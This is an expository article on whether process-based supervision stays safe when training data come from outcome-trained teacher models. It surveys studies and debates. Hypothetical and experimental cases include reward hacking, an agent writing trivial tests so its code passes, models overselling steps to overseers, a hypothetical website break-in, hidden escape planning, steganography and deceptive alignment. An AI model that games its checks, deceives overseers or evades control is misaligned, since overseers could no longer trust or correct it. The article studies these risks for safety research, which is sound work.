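# Process-based supervision when the training data come from outcome-trained models

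## Outcome supervision, process supervision and learning from another model

In process-based supervision, the trainer of an AI system scores or demonstrates the individual steps of a task, judging each by whether it is a good step to take. In outcome-based supervision, the usual alternative, the trainer judges only the result, such as whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. The distinction matters to AI safety because some researchers expect training on steps to avoid the cheating, manipulation and unwanted goals that training on results can produce.

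That expectation formed when people wrote the worked examples or graded the steps. Since early 2025, many models have learned from reasoning written by another model, which developers had often trained on outcomes. Whether the expectation still holds is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some terms.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on math word problems. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. One model reached the correct answer, 12, in an odd way. It correctly multiplied three by two to get six masks a day, but then wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day", that there are "2 days in a day", and that six times two is therefore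 12.

Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks because the final number matches, so every step before it gets credit, even if it is nonsense. Under process supervision, the first step passes and the second fails. The annotators hired by Uesato and colleagues looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that contains false information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before that point counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. A solution with five sound steps and a slip in the last line gets no credit under outcome supervision but nearly full marks under process supervision.

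A computer can easily check an answer by comparing two numbers, but checking the steps takes someone who understands the task and has time to read them. Much of the later history follows from this difference in effort.

The distinction applies well beyond arithmetic. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, set it out in their April 2022 essay *Supervise process, not outcomes*. In one of their examples, a developer could train an AI business adviser on the returns its trades and hires later bring in, or train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known. They saw a spectrum between the two approaches and expected most real systems to fall somewhere in the middle. Such a system might imitate human decisions and use a predictor of long-term results to choose among those that look equally good in advance.

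Process supervision therefore takes two forms. The trainer can grade the steps a model writes, or can hand it a worked solution to copy.

### How a language model learns from each

A language model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Researchers call this a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for any rule that maps a situation to the probabilities of actions. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The probability of a whole solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

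$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training changes $\theta$, and with it which texts are likely.

In reinforcement learning on results, the model writes solutions, a checker gives each a reward $r(x,y)$ (say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise), and the training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. It samples a group of solutions to one problem and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 solutions out of 16 are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole solution, making all of its text more probable if positive and less probable if negative.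 Training therefore makes whatever writing habits tend to precede correct answers more common, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problems.

Imitation training works from text that already exists. The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make each token of the given text more probable, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The model being trained writes nothing during this process, so it produces no result that could be checked. When the text comes from another model, the process is a kind of distillation, in which a student model learns from text supplied by a teacher model. That text is usually a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before its answer. One weakness, which Xu, Pang and colleagues point out in *RLKD*, is that the student sees only the path the teacher took, although the teacher could have gone several ways at every step. They also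 cite findings that students can reach correct answers by copying the form of long reasoning even when many of the intermediate steps are wrong.

It helps to have a measure of how far apart two policies are. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree exactly and grows as $Q$ gives low probability to things that $P$ often produces. Suppose a teacher continues a sentence with "so" 90% of the time and "wait" 10% of the time, while a student splits them evenly. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37 if the teacher is $P$ and 0.51 if the student is, so the order matters. Imitating a large sample of a teacher's text reduces the divergence with the teacher as $P$. Some newer methods minimise the divergence with the student as $P$, known as reverse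 KL.

Reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence to penalize a model for drifting too far from a reference policy. The penalty can be small. In the training runs discussed below, DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters. Their most process-based version learned by imitating the human-written worked solutions that come with the problems. For their most outcome-based version, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle.

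The process-based and outcome-based models gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. Among problems with a correct final answer, the process-based model's reasoning contained a mistake in 11.4% of cases, compared with 19.8% for the outcome-based model. These figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. Still, the pattern fits the face-mask example, since training on answers produced a model that was right about as often but more often relied on faulty reasoning when it was right.

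In the same experiments, Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which are separate models that predict how good a solution is. One of them learned only from whether the final answer was right, yet its judgements of individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer-based labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning against this reward model, instead of the answer check, cut reasoning mistakes from 12.4% to 5.5%. They explain that recognising a sound step of arithmetic is easier than working out the answer in one's head, and that bad steps in mathematics seldom lead to good answers. They warned against expecting the same result where bad behaviour improves the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

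Six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) studied a narrower question at a larger scale. They asked which kind of feedback produces the better reward model. Working at OpenAI with models built on GPT-4, they had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a much harder collection than GSM8K. The reward model trained on step labels scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. They tested it by having it choose the best of many candidate solutions, but did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the candidates.

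Choosing among candidate solutions with the step-trained reward model solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. An answer-trained reward model did worse, and fell further behind as the number of candidates grew. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the answer-trained one and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier DeepMind result to the number of step labels, since a small number of them does about as well as a large number of answer checks and a large number does better.

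Two details of this study look more interesting now than they did in 2023. First, a model supplied the labels for one experiment. The main comparison was not quite fair because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner one on small models. Human labels for it would have cost too much, and they used their large step-trained reward model as the labeller instead. Process supervision again did better. Second, the people whose labels trained that large model could see the correct final answer, and for most of the project they received solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong one.

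Both studies mention safety, and Lightman and colleagues argue briefly that rewarding reasoning people endorse is "inherently safer" than using results as a stand-in for good behaviour. But both studies measured only accuracy, in the answers or in the reasoning steps.

### Where the worked examples come from now

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to reason by rewarding its results. The company applied GRPO to a base model, which had only learned to predict text, with rewards for correct final answers and for putting the reasoning and answer in the required places. It did not reward the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions grew longer, and the model began checking its work and trying other approaches.

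DeepSeek also tried process rewards but gave them up. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and harder to tell whether a step is correct. Using a learned step-scorer also makes reward hacking more likely, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well that its designers would reject.

This first model, R1-Zero, wrote badly and mixed Chinese with English. To make its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up traces and ran reinforcement learning again. It then sampled several solutions from the resulting model for each problem in a large set and kept only the correct ones, using either fixed rules or another model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare answers with a reference. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because they were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples.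 Adding about 200,000 samples for tasks such as writing and translation brought the total to 804,745.

DeepSeek used this set to train R1 and to fine-tune six smaller models released by other companies, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It trained the smaller models only by imitation. To check how useful the traces were, the company also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

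| Test (% correct) | Reinforcement learning on the 32B model | Imitation of the teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Later work suggests that the ranking depends on how well the reinforcement learning is done. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that training the same base model on R1's solutions to fewer than 1,000 old AIME problems made it outperform versions trained directly by reinforcement learning. But in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong reinforcement-learned version of the 32B model averaged 93.6% over three tests, against 91.4% for one distilled from R1. A weaker reinforcement-learned version averaged only 85.1%, probably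 because its training questions were too easy.

Imitation spread anyway, most likely because it takes less computation. By DeepSeek's accounting, training R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of processor time, and producing the fine-tuning data took 5,000. Once a good teacher model exists, generating its reasoning traces takes little computation, and anyone can reuse them. The public collection OpenThoughts contains 114,000 examples with R1's reasoning. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) treats fine-tuning on such collections as an established alternative to reinforcement learning for smaller models.

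Large models now learn from other models too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that learned from a set of specialists. DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each of several areas, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. It fine-tuned each expert and then trained it with GRPO, using rewards for success in that expert's area. The released model is a single student that learned from all of these experts by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teachers score it token by token, using reverse KL. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) presents this as a general recipe, in which developers specialise copies of a model by reinforcement learning and then merge what the copies have learned into one model.

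Other reports vary the method. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, the developers used a reinforcement-learned version of the model to write up to four traces per question. They favoured questions on which the traces agreed, and used those traces to train again from the original pre-trained checkpoint. *Marathoner* (2026) applies the method to long computer tasks. A large model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 tasks through three programs that let it operate a computer. The developers kept the 40,820 attempts that earned the task's reward, about a quarter of the total if each program ran each task once, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate them.

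A developer can even train on the outputs of another company's model by accident. DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic text in the training data for R1's base model, but it noticed that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

### Does such a student count as process-supervised?

Uesato and colleagues classed imitation of worked solutions as the most process-based method they tried. By how they were trained, the small models that learned from R1's traces fit this category, since they received a target for every token of every step and were never rewarded for a right answer. However, the worked solutions in that study came from people. R1's traces came from a model in which reinforcement learning had made whatever led to correct answers more likely, and an outcome filter then removed the failures.

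The outcome-based model in the DeepMind experiments also learned by imitation, from its own solutions that had passed an answer check. DeepSeek later applied the same training step to its students, but with solutions from another model. Uesato and colleagues wrote that imitating traces filtered by outcome "blurs together" with reinforcement learning, and that which kind of supervision a model has had depends on the whole procedure that supplied the data.

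A student depends on outcomes directly if its own results change its training signal, as R1-Zero's did. Its dependence is inherited if its training signal comes from a teacher that was rewarded for results. The small models that learned from R1 have no direct dependence but considerable inherited dependence, as does a student whose every step is scored by an outcome-trained model. Is a student process-supervised, in the sense the safety argument requires, if its demonstrations or step scores come from an outcome-trained teacher?

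## The safety case for process supervision, premise by premise

That depends on what the safety argument requires, and its advocates have not all made the same argument. The safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, reports that it took many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what one advocate, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, meant. Byrnes had assumed that Karnofsky held the same view as Ought, but Karnofsky and Ought differed over how much of a model's thinking could safely go unread.

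### What the advocates proposed

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought begin with the premise that outcome supervision relies on proxies. Nobody knows how to write down an objective such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so developers train on measures of whether things seem good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into scoring well on these measures. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution is an easier way to get a high score, Ought expects some system to do it eventually.

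Their alternative is to trust a system the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope, which they expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought therefore wants process-based systems to break tasks down into parts that people can understand. A review of the evidence on iron supplements, for example, might start by defining the question and searching for papers. It would then check whether each paper reports a randomised trial with a low risk of bias, drop those that don't and combine the rest. A person can demonstrate or grade any of these steps without waiting to learn whether the supplements helped.

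Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom both Ought and Karnofsky credit with the idea, described it in terms of what he calls process-based reinforcement learning. The reward for an action depends on an overseer's evaluation, regardless of what happens when the system carries it out. The overseer might first read a justification, follow a debate or consult AI assistants. Christiano thought this about as risky as imitation learning and possibly more competitive. He also favoured smaller models, because he saw the amount of opaque end-to-end optimisation as more central to the problem.

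In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagined a company that expects to build world-changing AI within a year. One of its options is to give a system tasks of the form "produce a plan that looks good to humans" and reward the plan for how good it looks, regardless of what would happen if it were carried out. Karnofsky later described the procedure in more detail in forum comments. The system thinks for up to some maximum time, takes a step and repeats. At random moments, the overseer stops it before a step and has it propose several alternatives. The overseer then examines the reasoning behind them, and training moves the system towards the one the overseer likes best. In Byrnes's write-up, the update affects only what the system did since it finished the previous step.

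AI companies took up the idea too. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) called it possibly the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned it into a training method in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explained the reasoning behind the method in a separate post.

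These proposals contain four separate reasons to expect safety, and their authors rely on them to different degrees.

| Reason to expect safety | Ought | Christiano | Karnofsky | Anthropic | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training never rewards gaming a measure of results | Central | Central | Central | Yes | Central, for plans of several steps |
| The model learns only plans its overseer understands | Yes | Implied | Helpful | Yes | Central |
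| Little of the computation is hidden | Central | A separate measure: smaller models | Not needed | No | No |
| Long-range goals are less likely to form | Through limits on hidden computation | Expected, subject to evidence | Hoped for | Partly, for harmful subgoals | Not directly |

### No reward for gaming results

Suppose a system does something slightly improper during a task, such as exaggerating in an email to a supplier. If nobody notices and the task goes better, outcome-based training makes the system more likely to do it again. Over many rounds, the system can become bolder and better at hiding what it does. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky's proposal is meant to address this cycle, and agrees that it does. If the overseer scores the email before anyone sends it, the exaggeration's effect on the supplier can't change the score, so training rewards the exaggeration only if the overseer reads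 the email and likes it.

To get this benefit, training must be myopic as well as score individual steps. Myopic training reinforces each step only for that step's own reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so it can reinforce a poor step that made the overseer easier to please later on. GRPO isn't myopic when it spreads credit for a correct answer over the whole solution. Byrnes illustrates myopic training with an office worker who believes, with each new email, that the world will end when they press Send and that the boss will then judge the email on its merits. The worker cares about the recipient's reaction only to the extent that the boss might foresee it.

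Byrnes still sees a problem, because a model trained on approval learns to propose steps that look better than they are. He expects its explanations of those steps to grow more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false where auditors cannot check. Karnofsky answers that overselling a proposal is not the kind of habit that leads to humans losing control of AI, and Byrnes tends to agree. Having a person read a plan and register approval is also a simple process compared with everything else in the world that a system could interfere with. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA has the same limit, since it does not prevent cheating within a single step. They consider such cheating less dangerous because overseers can choose steps too small to do much damage, and because it is more likely to produce useless work than an attempt to gain resources.

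Deciding where a step begins is a harder problem. In the exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes imagined a hardware company that asks a system with internet access to design a cheaper lidar sensor, a device that measures distance with laser light. Before proposing its first step, the system breaks into a website and reads a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, which improves its proposal. The auditor, who sees only the proposal, gives it a high score, and training reinforces the break-in. Karnofsky replied that the overseer could forbid browsing while the system generates the alternatives for an audit. Byrnes's eventual write-up goes further by keeping the system offline while it thinks, perhaps with a stored copy of the internet. Byrnes thought the whole benefit came from this isolation, a claim Karnofsky had earlier denied.

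Christiano's version met a similar objection. One commenter argued that if an overseer judges a proposal by discussing it with a large group of people and AI assistants, then making the proposal already counts as acting, because it affects that discussion. Some advocates would also let the overseer see a few consequences. For an agent that operates a computer, Shah suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, since this seemed safe and would prevent silly mistakes. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as "before the consequences are seen", and that decision determines which kinds of cheating can still be rewarded.

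Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, challenged the whole premise in 2020 by arguing that approval can carry the same errors as reward. Write $M(s,a)$ for the overseer's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$. A myopic learner picks the action with the highest approval. Now define a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount that an ordinary reinforcement learner applies to the future. For that learner, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. With this reward the future terms cancel and leave $M(s,a)$, so the far-sighted learner picks the same actions as the myopic one. Suppose an overseer gives an action 10 points and would give the best following action 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the equivalent reward is 2.8,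 and adding back 7.2 for the future gives 10 again. Every set of approvals thus has a far-sighted reward that leads to the same behaviour, and Ngo concluded that myopic training has no inherent advantage.

Shah, who later helped to write MONA, accepted the equation but thought it mattered less than the kind of mistake overseers make. He argued that a slightly wrong reward can make a catastrophe the best available plan, because power and resources help with almost any long-term objective, while a slightly wrong approval is unlikely to do so. His example was a boat-racing game in which the trained system went round in circles instead of racing, which a person approving each move would have rejected. Alex Turner, another participant, added that the equation proves too much, because even if an overseer approved actions at random, there would still be a reward that makes the resulting behaviour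 optimal, yet random behaviour does not seek power.

Ngo answered that a useful overseer has to approve actions based on what they will lead to. If the overseer approves of whatever seems likely to bring in the most berries, the agent learns to gather any resources that help it get them. Shah said that an overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo thought someone assigning rewards could do the same.

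They ended up roughly agreeing that they differed over whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought that people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb. For example, he said most people reject killing one person to supply organs for five others without first comparing the predicted results. If he is right, much of the protection comes from the judge. His argument is persuasive when the judge is a person who rejects certain actions whatever they might achieve, but much weaker when the judge is a scoring model that learned which steps are good from which steps tend to lead to good outcomes.

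### Only plans the overseer understands

Karnofsky describes two ways an AI system might design a better solar panel. It could supply detailed instructions for factory workers and code that nobody can understand, and defend them by pointing out that its instructions have worked before. Or it could explain the engineering so well that a team of people could work out the rest of the design themselves. Training on results rewards the unexplained instructions if the panel works, but an overseer who must judge in advance has good reason to prefer the explanation. Karnofsky calls being understandable to people in this way legibility, and says it is related to process-based training but not the same thing. Anthropic ties the two more closely, and expects people to keep understanding each step because the system will have to justify it to them.

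Farquhar and colleagues explain why training might have this effect. A system can learn to take account of the future in two ways. The overseer can look ahead and give more reward to actions that seem useful for later (foresight via reward), or the training algorithm can use later rewards to reinforce the earlier actions that led to them (foresight via optimisation). They regard the second as the source of most of reinforcement learning's power. MONA allows only foresight via reward, so it gives a system no incentive to pursue a long plan whose merit the overseer cannot see. The system could still work faster than people, or propose a strategy nobody had thought of, as long as it could explain why the strategy would work.

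Ngo doubted that a supervisor could foresee enough to train a capable system without becoming open to manipulation. He imagined a system that receives a score after each paragraph of a novel meant to be a bestseller, and that plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. A prediction detailed enough to tell whether the book would sell may also be detailed enough for the propaganda to influence the supervisor, who then gives the opening a higher score. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but it would be useless for tasks such as building a rocket, where the supervisor must approve particular nuts and bolts months before anyone fits them. Ngo thought that engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so he doubted that predictions could be detailed enough for building rockets without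 also exposing the supervisor to propaganda.

Shah's solution is to make the overseer more capable than the system in training. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and the judge together with one debater can oversee the other. In iterated amplification, an overseer splits a hard evaluation into easier parts and gets AI help with them. The trained system can then surpass unaided people while remaining less capable than its overseer. Shah agreed that it matters a lot whether the overseer is more capable. When the system is more powerful than its overseer, he saw little reason to expect myopic training to do better than ordinary reinforcement learning at producing the intended behaviour in new situations.

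Even an overseer who understands each step may not see where the steps lead. Farquhar and colleagues concede that, at every step, the path to disastrous reward hacking might be the one that looks best to people. A commenter on Ought's essay questioned whether understandable parts make a large system understandable. The commenter expected to predict the failures of a system trained on a known outcome and environment better than those of an equally capable program made of thousands of lines of human-written code.

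### Little hidden computation

People can know what a component does only if they can see or infer how it works. Ought therefore wants to limit black-box computation and internal state that nobody can interpret. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry most about models that can hide extensive knowledge from people, on the scale of a new branch of science. They think that limiting computation and memory makes this less likely.

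They grant that no neural network fully meets their standard, since training adjusts every layer to improve the performance of the whole. Labelling a system's parts does not guarantee that people understand them either. MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and shogi, has one component that looks like a model of the game. But its developers trained all the components together to predict reward, so that component need not represent the game in a way people can interpret.

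Karnofsky's version doesn't rely on this premise. According to Byrnes, a system that thinks for five hours without anyone reading its thoughts and then proposes an email still counts as process-supervised, provided it had no internet access or human contact during that time. Karnofsky told Byrnes that the proposal doesn't require a method for interpreting a network's internals.

Byrnes objects that the word "process" is then misleading. Each entry in a log of the lidar project is the outcome of a stretch of hidden thinking, and the overseer scores only the entry. The log might show a sensible plan, search and summary, and so look like a record of the work. Byrnes calls the usual description "almost a shell game". The system could spend the first stretch planning an escape and then print a message meant to win someone's help.

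Byrnes suggests that part of the trouble is the word "step", which can mean either any amount of processing that ends in something an overseer can inspect, or a piece of processing too small and simple to contain dangerous planning. Karnofsky replied that he was not relying on small steps. He said there might well be room for dangerous planning, but he hoped that training would not produce it without specifically reinforcing it.

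They did agree that the length of a step matters. Byrnes compared three cases, each in his view more dangerous than the one before. In the first, someone inspects the activity of one of the 96 layers of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. In the second, the model runs through all 96 layers and prints a token for inspection. In the third, an agent does whatever it thinks best for three days, and its owner then checks whether the bank balance has gone up. A model that writes out a long reasoning trace before its answer falls somewhere between the second and third cases. If the overseer reads the whole trace, less of the model's thinking seems to be hidden.

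Reading a trace helps only to the extent that the trace records the thinking behind the answer. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that a model's written trace cannot show superhuman performance, be faithful to the computation that caused the answer, and be readable all at once. For example, chess endgame tables list the right move for every position with only a few pieces left, and there are far too many positions for any short explanation to cover. A model that played as well as the table could print a faithful trace that nobody could follow, or a readable story that was not the real reason for the move. Gwern adds that process supervision does not necessarily prevent steganography, the hiding of information in innocent-looking text.

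One reply to Gwern was to give up superhuman performance for now, since a human-level system with faithful and readable reasoning could already do a great deal of safety research. This is reasonable for a developer willing to stop at human level, but anyone who wants to go further still faces the trade-off.

Grading the trace may also make it less informative, because a model rewarded for its reasoning can learn to write whatever graders like to see. Shah recalled in 2025 that many people at OpenAI had preferred outcome-based training for safety reasons, because they did not want to put optimisation pressure on the written reasoning. One suggested compromise is to let the model think privately and score only a final written step. That protects the private reasoning from the graders, but it also gives up direct supervision of it and comes close to Karnofsky's version.

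### Fewer long-range goals

Karnofsky hopes that process supervision will make dangerous aims less likely to arise, as well as avoid rewarding bad behaviour. One reason he gave Byrnes is that training never rewards a system for affecting the world in unexpected and opaque ways. He placed less weight on containing a system that already had such aims.

Byrnes distinguishes between two ways a system can go wrong. It can stumble on a bad behaviour, get rewarded for it and do it more. Or it can already have a goal its trainers did not intend, behave well for as long as that is useful, and act on the goal when it finds an opportunity. He agrees that process supervision helps with the first problem. He expects it to do little about the second, because good thinking within a long step requires many of the abilities that a dangerous plan would need. Training on approval rewards a system for setting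 itself subgoals, planning ahead, inventing methods, noticing its own confusion and predicting how the audit will go, since all of these improve its proposals.

He also gives a reason why those abilities might come to serve long-term goals. An auditor approves of a step partly because of what the auditor expects it to lead to. A system that forms its own expectations about the future can therefore predict audits better, and wanting the expected results will usually help it win approval. In the lidar project, a system that wants the cheaper sensor to exist will tend to propose the same steps as one that wants only a high score for its next proposal. While the two behave alike, training will not favor one over the other. Training would correct a system that gave up approval now for the sake of something later. But a very capable system might first do this in a situation unlike any in training,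 when it would be too late to correct it.

Karnofsky agreed that unintended goals could still form, but thought this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended results. He thought this held even for a system trained entirely by reinforcement learning, as long as all the rewards were process-based. He also suggested that training on approval might give a system fewer misleading proxies to adopt as goals. Byrnes agreed that this was possible, but said it would show only that outcome supervision is worse.

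Some of their disagreement comes from having different kinds of AI in mind. Byrnes expected powerful systems to learn mainly by reinforcement learning, roughly as he thinks human brains do, and warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models. That warning matters less now that developers routinely train language models by reinforcement learning.

Several people who favour process supervision make no strong claim about goals. Shah told Ngo that myopic training is not particularly likely to produce myopic thinking, and did not count this as a major benefit. *MONA Three Month Later* (2025) acknowledges that the method does not directly address unintended goals, though it might help indirectly by keeping models from learning to encode their reasoning. Christiano said he would quickly change his mind if evidence showed that, at a given level of capability, process-based reinforcement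 learning was more likely to produce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of some other aim.

Carlsmith gives a further reason for doubt in *Scheming AIs*. He concludes that even short training episodes make goals reaching beyond the episode more likely if trainers use those episodes to produce long-term optimisation. Approving steps for their long-term usefulness seems to do this. The participants argued about this premise mostly from expectations about future systems. Byrnes gives the more detailed account of how the problem could arise, and Karnofsky's claim that the problem is less likely under process supervision is compatible with that account.

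### Where the judgements and demonstrations come from

The early proposals mostly assume that people supply the judgements and demonstrations, but they allow some substitutes. Ought wanted "human (or human-like) demonstrations and feedback", Anthropic expected "humans or their proxies" to discourage harmful subgoals, and Christiano allowed an overseer to consult AI assistants. A commenter on Ought's essay asked whether fine-tuned models have the safety profile of process-based or outcome-based systems. How much a human source matters depends on why process supervision is expected to be safe.

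If the only aim is to avoid rewarding the gaming of results, the judge need not be human, but results must not be able to affect the score. Farquhar and colleagues set a strict condition that approval must not include process rewards reverse-engineered from outcomes. A teacher that no longer changes meets the weaker condition that nothing the student does in the world can alter how the teacher scores it. But Ought was concerned that any measure of results is a flawed stand-in for what people want, and an outcome-trained teacher has already learned from such a measure.

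Expecting a model to learn only understandable plans assumes that whoever produced its training data understood them. A person who writes a worked solution normally understands it, but DeepSeek's smaller models learned to imitate traces whose reasoning nobody had to follow.

The MONA researchers have narrowed what an overseer may base approval on. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues listed prediction markets and a language model's assessment among the acceptable grounds. Three months later, *MONA Three Month Later* ruled out highly accurate simulators of the future, giving a prediction market as the example. If the overseer rates the outcome that such a simulator forecasts, a system can again gain by bringing about outcomes that people rate highly but would not want. An overseer who relies on a more powerful predictor must also worry whether it serves the overseer's interests.

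Ought's limits on hidden computation apply to the teacher that generates the training data as well as to the student. Stuhlmüller and Byun allow another system to construct a component only if people understand how that system behaves and built it for that purpose. A large outcome-trained teacher does not meet this condition, even if its student is small and simple.

The hope of avoiding long-range goals depends most heavily on human-written training data. Byrnes shared Karnofsky's optimism mainly for a system that learned almost entirely by imitating text written by people, since its plans would tend to keep to means and ends typical of people.

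In the 2020 discussion of Ngo's argument, one participant saw no significant difference between Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action, and myopic training to imitate a system that uses it. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, replied that the resulting models could still differ internally. If the original system had an odd habit, a model trained to imitate it would copy the habit, while a model that pursued the reward directly would not.

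## Evidence that optimising for outcomes teaches unwanted strategies

A student model can learn an unwanted strategy from its teacher only if the teacher has one. The safety case for process supervision rests on the assumption that training on outcomes produces such strategies, but the arguments described so far rely mostly on hypothetical cases such as the lidar project. Since 2025, researchers have tested this assumption on language models.

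Farquhar and colleagues ran the most direct test in their experiments with MONA, their approval-based training method. They divide reward hacking into single-step and multi-step hacks. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. MONA targets only multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an early step might weaken the check that a later step has to pass.

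### What each objective rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in each state $s_i$, the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a single step, $T$ is the last step of the episode, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over everything that might happen next. MONA removes the sum over later steps and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

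$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's approval.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A reviewer checks only that each test is correct, so thorough and trivial tests both get a reward of 0.9. The program then passes 60% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial. Ordinary training with no discount adds this later reward to the first, which gives thorough tests a total of 1.5 and trivial tests 1.9, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test are credited with only 0.9, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial ones.

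Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper shows in general terms which variables an agent has an incentive to control. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. This requires a path of arrows from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward in the agent's objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all the states and rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. Under MONA, the objective for an action contains only that step's reward and approval, so the agent has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing later.

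The incentive to oversell a step that Byrnes described therefore remains. The theorem concerns what training rewards, and a trained model may still do something else. A short-sighted agent can find the first half of a hack by chance if that half happens to earn a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model may pursue hacks its reinforcement learning never encouraged, if its developers have given it a "character" by other means. This could apply to a student model that had already picked up its habits from a teacher's reasoning traces.

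### Three experiments with the same step rewards

The first experiment follows the example of the tests and the program. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, trained on 649 short Python problems, with another 500 held back. The agent wrote ten tests for each problem, and a fixed copy of the same model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the code. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

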